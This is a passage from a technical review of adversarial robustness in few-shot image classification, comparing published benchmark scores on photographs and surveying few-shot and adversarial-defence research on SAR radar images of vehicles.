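The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same family as the pretraining tasks. A rotation changes which combinations of inputs separate the classes, but leaves the distance between the classes and the amount of noise unchanged. The same τ is therefore right for every task, and the network can learn it once. Real classes differ in both respects, so a vehicle that closely resembles another, or whose images vary more, would need a different τ. The theorem does not show that the network could infer that τ from a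 few examples.

The proof also covers only two classes. In a 5-way task, the attacker can aim for whichever of the four wrong classes is easiest to reach. If a query had a 90% chance of withstanding an attack towards each wrong class, and these chances were independent, it would withstand all four attacks only 66% of the time.

The 1/N rate is also not enough to determine how accurate the classifier is with five examples, because the constant in front of it may depend on the dimension, the noise, the class centres and the budget. Doubling the number of examples should eventually halve the excess error, but if the constant is large, the bound is not useful at small N. The √d result suggests that the constant can be large when the attack is strong.

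Kumano also tried adversarial pretraining on real images, where the Gaussian assumptions do not hold. The networks were six-layer transformers with ordinary attention, and pretraining did not include the test classes. Each task had two classes, with 50 clean examples of each. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

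Some robustness thus carried over to new classes. But guessing would score 50% in these tasks, so the network did little better than chance under attack on Tiny ImageNet. It had also received ten times as many examples per class as in a 5-shot task. The attacks altered a compressed, 512-number description of each image instead of its pixels, so these scores are not comparable with those from the usual few-shot tests.

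## How much robustness survives at one, five and ten shots

Theory cannot settle how much robustness a real network keeps with a few photographs of each class, so it has to be measured. In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared six methods when they introduced RESISTANCE, which averages a network trained on episodes with one trained on all base classes. They tested each method with a 12-layer ResNet against AutoAttack at 8/255 on 2,000 random 5-way tasks.

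The comparison covers Mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100. FC100 has the same 32 by 32 pixel images as CIFAR-FS but splits the classes by broad category, so fewer base classes closely resemble its test classes. In the table, "kept" is robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, and "gain" is the increase in robust accuracy, in points, from four more images per class. Simple transfer is Subramanya and Pirsiavash's method, which uses ordinary adversarial training.

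| Collection and method | 1-shot, clean / robust | Kept | 5-shot, clean / robust | Kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mini-ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Adversarial querying | 41.89 / 17.81 | 43% | 64.47 / 25.72 | 40% | 7.9 |
| Robust MAML | 37.52 / 24.14 | 64% | 62.75 / 36.12 | 58% | 12.0 |
| Simple transfer | 43.97 / 28.47 | 65% | 61.65 / 45.23 | 73% | 16.8 |
| All classes at once (2022) | 45.81 / 32.61 | 71% | 64.60 / 47.59 | 74% | 15.0 |
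| Defensive Few-shot Learning | 47.16 / 31.62 | 67% | 64.95 / 46.50 | 72% | 14.9 |
| RESISTANCE | 50.28 / 33.71 | 67% | 68.79 / 50.52 | 73% | 16.8 |
| **CIFAR-FS** | | | | | |
| Adversarial querying | 47.40 / 27.46 | 58% | 65.78 / 41.56 | 63% | 14.1 |
| Robust MAML | 41.78 / 25.27 | 60% | 65.61 / 27.77 | 42% | 2.5 |
| Simple transfer | 47.24 / 32.86 | 70% | 64.44 / 43.19 | 67% | 10.3 |
| All classes at once (2022) | 48.13 / 35.76 | 74% | 66.99 / 50.91 | 76% | 15.2 |
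| Defensive Few-shot Learning | 50.74 / 35.71 | 70% | 65.84 / 50.64 | 77% | 14.9 |
| RESISTANCE | 55.78 / 41.57 | 75% | 74.83 / 58.76 | 79% | 17.2 |
| **FC100** | | | | | |
| Adversarial querying | 31.72 / 17.14 | 54% | 41.07 / 22.13 | 54% | 5.0 |
| Robust MAML | 28.25 / 17.57 | 62% | 42.25 / 20.08 | 48% | 2.5 |
| Simple transfer | 33.64 / 20.31 | 60% | 44.57 / 28.33 | 64% | 8.0 |
| All classes at once (2022) | 34.21 / 21.94 | 64% | 46.12 / 30.98 | 67% | 9.0 |
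| Defensive Few-shot Learning | 34.80 / 21.09 | 61% | 47.73 / 30.97 | 65% | 9.9 |
| RESISTANCE | 37.75 / 23.18 | 61% | 51.69 / 34.66 | 67% | 11.5 |

RESISTANCE has the highest clean and robust accuracy in all six tests. On Mini-ImageNet, it correctly classifies a third of attacked queries with one photograph per class and half with five. On FC100, it correctly classifies only 23% with one and 35% with five.

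Random guessing would score 20%. Adversarial querying scores below that at one shot on Mini-ImageNet and FC100. Robust MAML scores 17.57% at one shot on FC100 and only matches guessing at five shots.

The share of accuracy kept under attack makes weak classifiers look more robust than they are, because a classifier that ignored the image would score 20% with or without an attack and so keep 100%. Counting only accuracy above 20% is stricter. By that measure, RESISTANCE keeps 13.71 of 30.28 points at one shot on Mini-ImageNet, or 45%, and 30.52 of 48.79 points at five shots, or 63%. On FC100, the shares are 18% and 46%. More photographs therefore raise clean accuracy and reduce the proportion of it lost to an attack.

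These scores also depend on the size of the network. With a small four-layer network, RESISTANCE's robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet is 25.15% at one shot and 35.81% at five. Adversarial querying gains almost no robustness from the larger network. Its five-shot robust accuracy rises only from 24.68% to 25.72%, while its clean accuracy rises from 50.12% to 64.47%.

### Smaller and larger budgets

The budget of 8/255 is a convention, and a real opponent might change an image by less or more. Dong and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on four of the methods at four other budgets. The table gives some of the robust accuracies in per cent.

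| Method and test | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISTANCE, Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 39.24 | 37.06 | 33.71 | 29.76 | 27.65 |
| RESISTANCE, Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 58.57 | 54.85 | 50.52 | 47.33 | 44.10 |
| RESISTANCE, CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 46.07 | 43.39 | 41.57 | 38.57 | 36.01 |
| RESISTANCE, CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 64.18 | 61.35 | 58.76 | 56.18 | 52.35 |
| All classes at once (2022), Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 52.63 | 50.95 | 47.59 | 44.99 | 40.92 |
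| Defensive Few-shot Learning, Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 53.45 | 50.42 | 46.50 | 43.08 | 38.69 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the attack budget grows, with no collapse beyond 8/255, the budget used in training. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, RESISTANCE's accuracy drops about ten points between 0 and 4/255 and about 14 more between 4/255 and 12/255.

Going from one photograph per class to five usually raises accuracy under attack by more than tripling the perturbation limit lowers it. On Mini-ImageNet, RESISTANCE scores 44.10% with five photographs at 12/255 and 39.24% with one photograph at 4/255. The other three methods show the same pattern on both datasets, except robust MAML on CIFAR-FS.

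The attack budget can also change which method performs better. Defensive Few-shot Learning, which trains on episodes, leads the 2022 all-class method by 0.8 points at 4/255 but trails it by 2.2 points at 12/255. The order also reverses on CIFAR-FS. This fits Dong and colleagues' view that training on all classes at once helps most against strong attacks.

### The missing ten-shot score

No published paper appears to report robust accuracy for 5-way tasks with ten or more images in every class. The closest test, by Nayak and colleagues on CIFAR-FS, gave each of the five classes a random number of support images, from one up to a set maximum, so a single score mixes different shot counts. The attacks also seem to have bypassed the blurring filter that protects their system.

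Tests with more images per class exist for other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tuned CLIP's prompts with up to 16 images per class, but on datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) also uses 16 and reports 68.93% accuracy on pet breeds at a perturbation size of 4/255, under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Tests of LeFCert used ten images per class, but the attacker altered only the support images.

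One-shot and five-shot scores are not enough to predict a ten-shot score. In the common comparison, the gain from one shot to five ranges from 2.5 to 17 points, and two measurements cannot show where a curve levels off. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide. In the tests of Agarwal and colleagues, undefended learners gained only two to five points on average between five and ten images, but in the Gaussian example, robust accuracy kept rising long after clean accuracy had reached its maximum.

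### Why published scores disagree

Two teams have tested simple transfer on Mini-ImageNet with a 12-layer ResNet and 20-step PGD at 8/255. Subramanya and Pirsiavash, who designed the method, got 25.32% robust accuracy at one shot and 38.83% at five, while Dong and colleagues got 30.13% and 47.85%. Differences in training are a more likely cause of the gap than the length of the attack, because Subramanya and Pirsiavash still got 38.62% at five shots after 200 steps.

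On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet under PGD, Subramanya and Pirsiavash found that simple transfer beat adversarial querying by about one point with a ResNet-18, while Dong and colleagues found a lead of 17 points.

On CIFAR-FS, the reported scores for adversarial querying itself differ. Dong and colleagues got 44.01% with it at five shots, close to the scores of Goldblum and colleagues and about ten points above the version that Subramanya and Pirsiavash rebuilt. Against this stronger version, simple transfer led by about two points instead of five.

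Other disagreements come from the test. The table shows how adversarial querying scored at one shot on Mini-ImageNet in tests by three teams.

| Tested by | Learner or network | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2 | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | 37.91 | 20.59 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | MAML | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | 21.42 | 17.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | MAML, four layers | 10-step PGD, 2/255 | 29.6 | 24.9 |
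| Dong and colleagues | Four layers | 20-step PGD, 8/255 | 33.67 | 18.52 |
| Dong and colleagues | Four layers | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 33.67 | 16.66 |

The highest robust accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues, who allowed the attacker a quarter of the usual budget. Their method beats guessing by five points at that budget, but at 8/255 its accuracy is at or below chance.

PGD can also rank methods wrongly. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with a four-layer network, robust MAML scored higher than adversarial querying under PGD (27.61% versus 26.33%) but lower under AutoAttack (15.39% versus 25.04%). On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with the larger network, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the six methods' scores by 2.6 to 9.7 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. Scores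 from single-step attacks, like the early ones for ADML, are less reliable than those from PGD or AutoAttack.

The common comparison has some oddities of its own:

- On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, robust MAML scores 24.14% at 8/255 and 25.08% at 10/255, although a larger budget can only help the attacker.
- On 5-shot FC100 with the four-layer network, robust MAML scores 17.67% under PGD and 18.75% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test.
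- The 5-shot PGD scores on Mini-ImageNet for adversarial querying and the 2022 all-class method match those in the team's 2022 paper to two decimal places, so they may come from the earlier tests.

The first two involve differences of about one point, so a lead of that size means little. But they cannot explain why adversarial querying trails the four best methods by at least 19 points on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet.

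### The claim of robustness at 0.30

*ANROT-HELANet* reports a much higher score, 66.0% on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, against single-step FGSM at an epsilon of 0.30. The paper's formula adds the perturbation to feature maps inside the network, but its results table describes it as applied to the images. An epsilon of 0.30 on features cannot be compared with a pixel budget of 8/255, and if the attack does change pixels, one large step is a poor way to search such a wide range.

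The paper also gives scores for a version without adversarial training. Both rows below are 5-shot accuracies on Mini-ImageNet, in per cent.

| Epsilon | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 88.1 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Without | 88.1 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 36.6 | 35.6 |

The attack appears to be weak. In the second row, the version without adversarial training loses no accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.05 and still scores 35.6% at 0.30, whereas 20-step PGD reduced other undefended learners to 0.00% at 8/255, or about 0.03.

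The shape of the curve is also suspicious if the attack acts on pixels. At 128/255, or about 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat the 20% expected from guessing. But the undefended ANROT-HELANet loses less than five points between 0.15 and 0.30 and seems to level off well above 20%.

The paper also reports the size of the loss inconsistently. Its text gives a drop of 28.9% at 0.15 for the version with attention, but its table works out to a drop of 14.2 points with adversarial training and 47.7 without. The 66.0% figure shows resistance only to a single-step attack, so it is not comparable with RESISTANCE's scores.

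### Guaranteed accuracy

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods provide a lower bound, which is the share of queries proven to be classified correctly under any attack within the budget.

Interval bound propagation, which follows the range of permitted pixel values through the network, can be too cautious. Suppose an image has two pixels, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, and the attacker can change each by 0.03. One unit in the network computes a − b, which then lies between 0.14 and 0.26. Another computes a + b, which lies between 0.94 and 1.06. Let the correct class's lead over its rival be

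(a + b) − 3(a − b) − 0.2

The lead is 0.2 on the unaltered image. Taking the worst end of each range gives 0.94 − 0.78 − 0.2 = −0.04, so the method cannot guarantee the answer. But the attacker cannot reverse the answer, because the lowest lead they can reach is 0.02. The calculation gives a lower figure because it sets a to 0.57 in the first bracket and 0.63 in the second, although a pixel can have only one value. The gap between the calculated and true lowest leads can grow from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep the ranges narrow.

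Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained a ResNet-18 this way for 1,000 epochs. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with perturbations of up to 8/255, it classified 28.12% of queries correctly under PGD, and 23.25% were guaranteed to be classified correctly under any attack of that size. Its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. With a linear classifier instead of calibrated centroids, the guaranteed share was 21.79%.

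The same network with ordinary adversarial training scored 48.89% on clean images and 27.16% under PGD. The guarantee therefore lowered clean accuracy by 11 points but did not reduce measured robustness.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) uses random noise to obtain a guarantee for ProtoNet. The system makes at least 1,000 noisy copies of the query, scales the features of each copy to length one and averages them. It then chooses the class whose prototype is nearest to that average. Averaging limits how far an attacker can move the features. If the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the image by a total length r moves the average by at most about 0.8r/σ.

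Let g be the averaged features, c₁ the nearest prototype and c₂ the second nearest. The distance from g to the boundary between them is

γ = ( ‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖² ) / ( 2‖c₂ − c₁‖ )

and no change shorter than about 1.25γσ can alter the answer. If g is 0.6 from the first prototype and 0.8 from the second, and the prototypes are 0.7 apart, γ is 0.2. With σ = 1, the guarantee then covers changes up to a length of 0.25.

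The formula in the paper has ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator, but the paper's derivation leads to the unsquared distance. In the example, the printed version would give a length of 0.36 instead of 0.25. It overstates the guarantee whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

Even the correct guarantee is too small to cover the usual attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with Euclidean length 1.74 for a CIFAR-FS image and 4.6 for a Mini-ImageNet image. With one shot, each prototype has length 1, so γ cannot exceed 1 and the guarantee at σ = 1 cannot exceed 1.25. More noise would extend the guarantee but also hide more of the image.

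The guarantee is also probabilistic, because the system estimates the average from a limited number of copies. At the default setting, the guarantee could be wrong for about 0.6% of images in a 5-way task. The system returned no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of images, depending on the collection and settings. Certification took 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. Pautov and colleagues plot certified accuracy against the length of the change, so no single figure corresponds directly to the 23.25% from interval bound propagation.

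### From five classes to dozens

RESISTANCE correctly classifies 50.52% of attacked queries on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, where each query has four wrong classes. A working vehicle recogniser may have dozens. Adding a class to a nearest-prototype classifier cannot correct a query that an attack already causes it to misclassify, and it gives the attacker another target. If the added classes are like the first five, accuracy under attack will therefore be at most about 50%.

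How far accuracy falls depends on whether the same queries are vulnerable to every wrong class. If they are, accuracy might hardly fall. At the other extreme, every query has the same chance q of withstanding an attack towards each wrong class, independently of the other attacks. With N classes, the survival rate is then q to the power N − 1, so a 50% survival rate with five classes requires q to be about 0.84.

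In an intermediate case, q varies from query to query, and high values are more common than low ones. If the probability density of q is proportional to q^3.08, the average survival rate is 4.08/(4.08 + N − 1), which also gives about 51% for five classes. The table compares the last two cases, in per cent.

| Number of classes | Guessing | Same q for every query | q varies between queries |
|---|---|---|---|
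| 5 | 20 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 9 |

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that a 5-way score is a poor guide to performance on a 40-way task. Both also assume that the added classes are no more alike than the random ones in Mini-ImageNet, but a vehicle recogniser may have to separate several similar trucks.

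## Few-shot and adversarial research on radar images of vehicles

Nearly all the scores so far come from photographs. Radar researchers have studied both how to learn from a few images and how to resist attacks, but in separate papers. Most of those papers use the same small collection of vehicles.

### What a radar image of a vehicle contains

A SAR system sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. *Few-shot SAR target classification via meta-learning with hybrid models* (2024) explains that combining echoes recorded along the flight path gives the resolution of a much larger antenna, by day or night and in any weather. The image records the strength of the echo from each small patch of ground. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, a vehicle seven metres long and three wide covers only about 23 by 10 patches.

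Most of the echo comes from a few strongly reflecting parts, called scattering centres. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, use a standard model that adds up the echoes of these parts, each with its own position, strength and dependence on angle. A corner where three surfaces meet sends pulses back over a wide range of directions and appears as a bright point. A long flat side is bright only when the radar faces it almost squarely. In the model, its echo varies as

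sin(u)/u, where u = (2πL/λ) sin φ

L is the length of the side, λ the radar's wavelength and φ the angle from square-on. For a two-metre side and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the echo first falls to zero at 0.45 degrees. An image with 0.3-metre resolution combines echoes from about three degrees of the flight path, so a bright line along the vehicle's side can almost vanish from an image taken five degrees further around the vehicle.

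The ground around the vehicle looks grainy because of speckle. Each patch contains many small reflectors, such as stones or blades of grass, whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact distances from the radar. Two patches of the same field can therefore differ greatly in brightness. In their review of fifty years of radar recognition, Zhou and colleagues name speckle as one reason networks overfit to a few examples.

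A vehicle casts a shadow behind it in the image, where it has blocked the radar pulses. The shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees, 2.5 metres at 45 degrees and 1.4 metres at 60 degrees. A network that has learned to recognise a vehicle partly by its shadow loses much of that information at steeper angles.

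### MSTAR and the collections that followed

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced MSTAR in the mid-1990s. It contains radar images of ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a bulldozer and a truck, taken from all directions about one degree apart. In the usual test, a network trains on 2,747 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees.

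Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR, although accuracy on the usual test has reached nearly 99%. They criticise its ideal conditions, with the vehicle in the centre of the image and most of the public images taken at one grassy location. Their list of public vehicle collections includes the following.

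| Collection | Year | Vehicle types | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 1995 | 10 | 14,557 | Measured, mostly military |
| Gotcha | 2012 | 13 | Raw echoes | Measured, civilian |
| SARSIM | 2017 | 14 | 21,168 | Simulated |
| SAMPLE | 2019 | 10 | 2,690 | Simulated and measured pairs, MSTAR vehicles |
| ATRNet-STAR | 2025 | 40 | 194,324 | Measured, civilian |

Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR, by far the largest of these datasets. A drone imaged 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle in two radar bands, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The five scenes include a city, a factory and woodland, where buildings and trees partly hide some vehicles. The dataset gives researchers many more base classes, but none of its vehicles is military.

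### How few-shot studies use MSTAR

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MSMC*, and the 2024 hybrid study split MSTAR the same way. Seven vehicles are base classes: the BMP2, BTR60, BTR70, D7, T62, T72 and ZIL131. The three novel classes are the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM-2 reconnaissance vehicle and the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun. Chen and colleagues chose these three because they are the only ones with images at 15, 17 and 30 degrees, so the "novel" vehicles are the best documented in the collection.

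Each task is 3-way, so guessing would score 33%. Training tasks can use 35 different sets of three vehicles from the seven base classes, but every test task uses the same three novel classes. By comparison, Mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes allow 15,504 different 5-way tasks. Chen and colleagues averaged over 1,000 test tasks, which accounts for random variation in the support images but doesn't measure how accuracy would change with other vehicles.

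Support and query images have the same or different depression angles, depending on the test. In both studies, the experimenters draw support images at random from all directions around the vehicle. If all directions are equally likely, a query is on average 90 degrees from a single support image, 30 degrees from the nearest of five and 16 degrees from the nearest of ten. More shots therefore help partly by covering more sides of the vehicle.

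The June 2026 study *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* sets a task closer to everyday use, in which a model trains on some classes first and learns the others in later sessions. It combines four radar collections into 24 classes of vehicles and aircraft, and uses ordinary overhead pictures to guide the radar features.

### Clean accuracy at one, five and ten shots

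The hybrid method trains two copies of a MAML-style learner, with a learned step size for every weight, and blends their predictions. With one image per class at 17 degrees, a single learner scored 90.67%. Adding a second learner with a fixed blend raised the score to 94.08%, and learning the blend raised it only slightly further, to 94.14%.

MSMC extends ProtoNet with a feature extractor that also processes three enlarged crops of each image, to pick up details such as a gun barrel. It also adds a contrastive loss during training, on rotated, flipped, blurred and noisy copies of the images. At 15 degrees, the contrastive loss alone raised ProtoNet's 1-shot accuracy from 77.63% to 93.07%, the crops alone raised it to 84.15%, and the two together raised it to 95.02%.

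The table gives 3-way accuracy in per cent, first with one shot and then with five. ProtoNet's scores come from tests by Chen and colleagues.

| Depression angle, support / query | ProtoNet | Hybrid method | MSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° / 15° | 77.63 / 87.59 | 89.24 / 96.70 | 95.02 / 98.56 |
| 17° / 15° | 75.36 / 83.05 | – | 93.40 / 97.60 |
| 17° / 17° | 75.40 / 84.79 | 94.14 / 96.78 | 94.27 / 97.83 |
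| 30° / 30° | 73.60 / 82.34 | 89.00 / 95.04 | 91.47 / 96.46 |
| 17° / 30° | 68.06 / 74.07 | – | 89.44 / 94.98 |

When the support images stay at 17 degrees and the query angle changes from 17 to 30 degrees, MSMC loses 4.8 points at one shot and 2.9 at five, while ProtoNet loses 7.3 and 10.7. Training can evidently make features less sensitive to a moderate change of angle.

Methods that score well on MSTAR do not always score well on other radar tasks. On a 3-way test with low-resolution (about ten metres) satellite images of ships, the hybrid method scored 43.20% at one shot and 50.88% at five.

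In *Diffusion-augmented direct classification*, Ying, Ke and colleagues argue that meta-learning needs labelled images of many categories, which SAR collections rarely have. Their method trains an image generator on unlabelled radar images, tunes it on the few labelled images of each vehicle, and then trains a small classifier on a mix of real and generated images. On MSTAR, accuracy was over 73% with five images per class and over 85% with ten. These scores are lower than MSMC's, but the test was set up differently and the method needs no labelled base classes.

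### New scenes and larger changes of angle

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) used the 40 civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR to measure how well features still distinguish vehicles when conditions change. The classifier gave each query the label of the nearest image in the full labelled training set, so the test was not few-shot. The features came from three versions of DINOv2, the image-only model from the defect-detection study. The first was trained only on ordinary pictures, the second also on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections, and the third on all of these plus unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images. The table gives accuracy on the 40 vehicles, in per cent.

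| Change between training and test images | Ordinary pictures only | Plus other radar images | Plus ATRNet-STAR images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 84.1 | 96.7 |
| Simple background to complex | 6.2 | 20.8 | 45.2 |
| Depression from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 11.5 | 26.8 | 57.8 |
| Direction from a 60° sector to the other 300° | 13.5 | 31.1 | 59.7 |

Features learned from ordinary pictures work poorly on these radar images, even when training and test conditions match. Using a larger model helps only a little; a version of the newer DINOv3 with almost seven billion weights scored 44.0% in the first row. When Inkawhich plotted features for MSTAR vehicles, the untuned DINOv2 grouped images by whether they were simulated or measured instead of by vehicle.

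Training on radar images improves the results in every row, but the largest gains after a change of conditions come from the third version of the extractor, which had already trained on unlabelled images of all 40 vehicles in the test. Such images would be unavailable for a rarely imaged vehicle, so the middle column is a better guide to how well the method would work on one. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* describes the same problem with few-shot methods in general, which usually depend on base classes, knowledge from another source or unlabelled data.

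These results provide context for MSMC's small loss between depression angles of 17 and 30 degrees. That test changes the angle by only 13 degrees, draws support images from all directions, and keeps the same type of background.

### Adversarial training when images are plentiful

Studies of adversarial defences on MSTAR train and test networks on the same ten vehicle types, with hundreds of images of each. Adversarial training works well under those conditions, at least against the kind of attack used in training.

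Peng and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training on AConvNet, a small network with about 300,000 weights. One used PGD, which can alter every pixel. The other used simulated reflectors, which add the radar signature of a few extra scattering centres to the image. These changes are more realistic for radar than arbitrary changes to pixels. During training, a short search chose three reflectors for each image. The test used a more thorough search. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

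| Test images | No defence | Trained on reflectors | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One added reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Each defence lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, far less than adversarial querying does on photographs. But neither protects against the attack that the other was trained on. PGD training left the network almost as vulnerable to added reflectors as it was without a defence, and training on reflectors lowered its accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. A good PGD score on radar images is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an opponent who changes what the radar receives. The scores are slightly higher than they would be on a random sample, because the attacked images were all ones that eight undefended networks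 had classified correctly.

The same study found that undefended networks differed widely in their vulnerability to attack. With a PGD budget of about 0.8/255, the attack changed AConvNet's prediction on 2.3% of images, ResNet-50's on 10.6% and MobileNetV2's on 100%. If a defence is tested on only one network, much of its score may therefore come from the network itself.

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 against both kinds of attack together. For each image, they made one copy altered by PGD, with seven steps and a budget of 8/255, and another with three reflectors added to the vehicle. A contrastive loss then used the class labels to pull together the features of all images of the same vehicle, attacked or clean. Finally, they added a linear classifier and trained the whole network to identify the vehicles.

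Before the attacks, the training set had 27,000 images, or about 2,700 per vehicle. These were random crops of MSTAR's original images, roughly ten from each, so the network had fewer than 27,000 independent views. Adding the attacked copies brought the training set to 81,000 images.

FACTUAL scored 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% on a mixture of PGD and added-reflector attacks. A network without a defence scored 99.6% and 44.5%. Under PGD alone, FACTUAL scored 89.6%, so if the mixture contained equal numbers of each attack, its accuracy on added reflectors must have been about 99%. Peng and colleagues got only 46.3% against three reflectors after training on them, so the reflector attack in the FACTUAL test was probably much weaker.

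Wang and colleagues also listed earlier results on the same data. Plain adversarial training had 60.47% accuracy both clean and under PGD, and the best earlier contrastive method had 95.09% clean and 80.92% under PGD. Identical clean and attacked scores are unusual and suggest that the plain adversarial training went badly, since the network trained by Peng and colleagues kept 96.5% clean accuracy at the smaller budget. The earlier methods used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than FACTUAL's network, so part of FACTUAL's lead may come from network size. FACTUAL was tested against the same types of attack it was trained on, and its published tests do not include AutoAttack.

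Another approach repairs the image before classifying it. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) finds the vehicle's strongest scattering points and uses their arrangement to guide a network that rebuilds the image. Small perturbations should disturb this arrangement less than the image's visual features. The network also learns to separate out information that does not help identify the vehicle, so that the rebuilt image can omit it. On MSTAR, accuracy was over 90% against weak perturbations and above 60% against stronger ones. As with the blurring filter for photographs, such scores are reliable only if the attack can target the repair step as well as the classifier.

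### Robustness that comes from the background

A high score under attack does not prove that a network recognises the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "negative robustness" for networks that seem robust because they rely too much on the background instead of the vehicle's own reflections. Earlier studies had found that the background in SAR images influences a network's decisions.

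A network can appear robust to attack because it relies on the ground around a vehicle, even if it is poor at recognising the vehicle itself. Suppose it adds up evidence for the correct vehicle, 1 unit from the vehicle and 3 from the ground. An attacker who can alter only the vehicle's part of the image removes 2 units, which lowers the total from 4 to 2 and leaves the answer correct. If the same vehicle then appears on unfamiliar ground that contributes nothing, the total is 1 without an attack and −1 with one, so the attack now makes the answer wrong.

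MSTAR makes this shortcut easy to learn because its training and test images show similar ground. If a patch of grass appears in images of one vehicle but not another, the grass helps to identify the vehicle. The vehicle also occupies a small part of the image, so the network has far more ground than vehicle to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues' direct evidence comes from heat maps, which estimate which parts of an image influence a network's answer. Some highlight the ground more than the vehicle. Heat maps are only a rough guide, but an attack also suggests that the networks rely on the background. It bends the image slightly, with larger changes allowed in the background than on the vehicle. Averaged over eight networks, it succeeded against 78.62% of correctly classified images, compared with 72.95% for PGD. Because the attack also bends the vehicle a little, we can't tell how much of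 its success came from changing the background alone.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a ResNet adversarially trained with PGD. The success rate of PGD fell from 79.13% to 48.33%, and that of the bending attack fell from 81.73% to 62.95%. Here too, the defence protected less well against a kind of change that was not used in training. PGD still succeeded on about half of the images. This is much worse than the 86.5% accuracy that Peng and colleagues reported, but they used a different network and divided the data differently.

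The fall to 45.2% on complex backgrounds in Inkawhich's tests is consistent with reliance on the background, but it could also be because trees and buildings in those scenes hide parts of some vehicles and add bright echoes. A cleaner test would place the same radar signature of a vehicle on different ground and change nothing else.

The background may also raise few-shot scores. In the MSTAR tasks, the five support images of a vehicle and its queries usually show the same kind of ground, and a prototype averages the ground along with the vehicle. Some few-shot methods therefore try to suppress the background by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each position in the feature map and multiplying the features by it. This can raise clean accuracy by making similar vehicles easier to separate, but it may not make the network more robust, because an attacker can try to change these weights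 too.

### No study of few-shot radar recognition under attack

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that attacks a few-shot SAR recogniser or trains one with adversarial queries, though one may exist. The few-shot papers described here measure accuracy on unaltered images, and the defence papers train the network on hundreds of images of every vehicle it must recognise.

This gap can be easy to miss because papers use "robustness" in different senses. Chen and colleagues use it to mean accuracy after a change of depression angle. *HRRPGraphNet++* (2025) uses it to mean resistance to noise in a related few-shot task, recognising aircraft from radar range profiles. A range profile is a single line of echo strengths by distance, not an image. Accuracy on simulated profiles was 82.3% at one shot, 91.8% at five and 94.7% at 20. It was 68.7% when the noise was as strong as the signal.

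Random noise is a much milder test than an attack of the same size. In the earlier example of a feature that sums 7,056 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255 moves the feature by 2.2. If the signs of those changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the feature typically moves by only 0.03.

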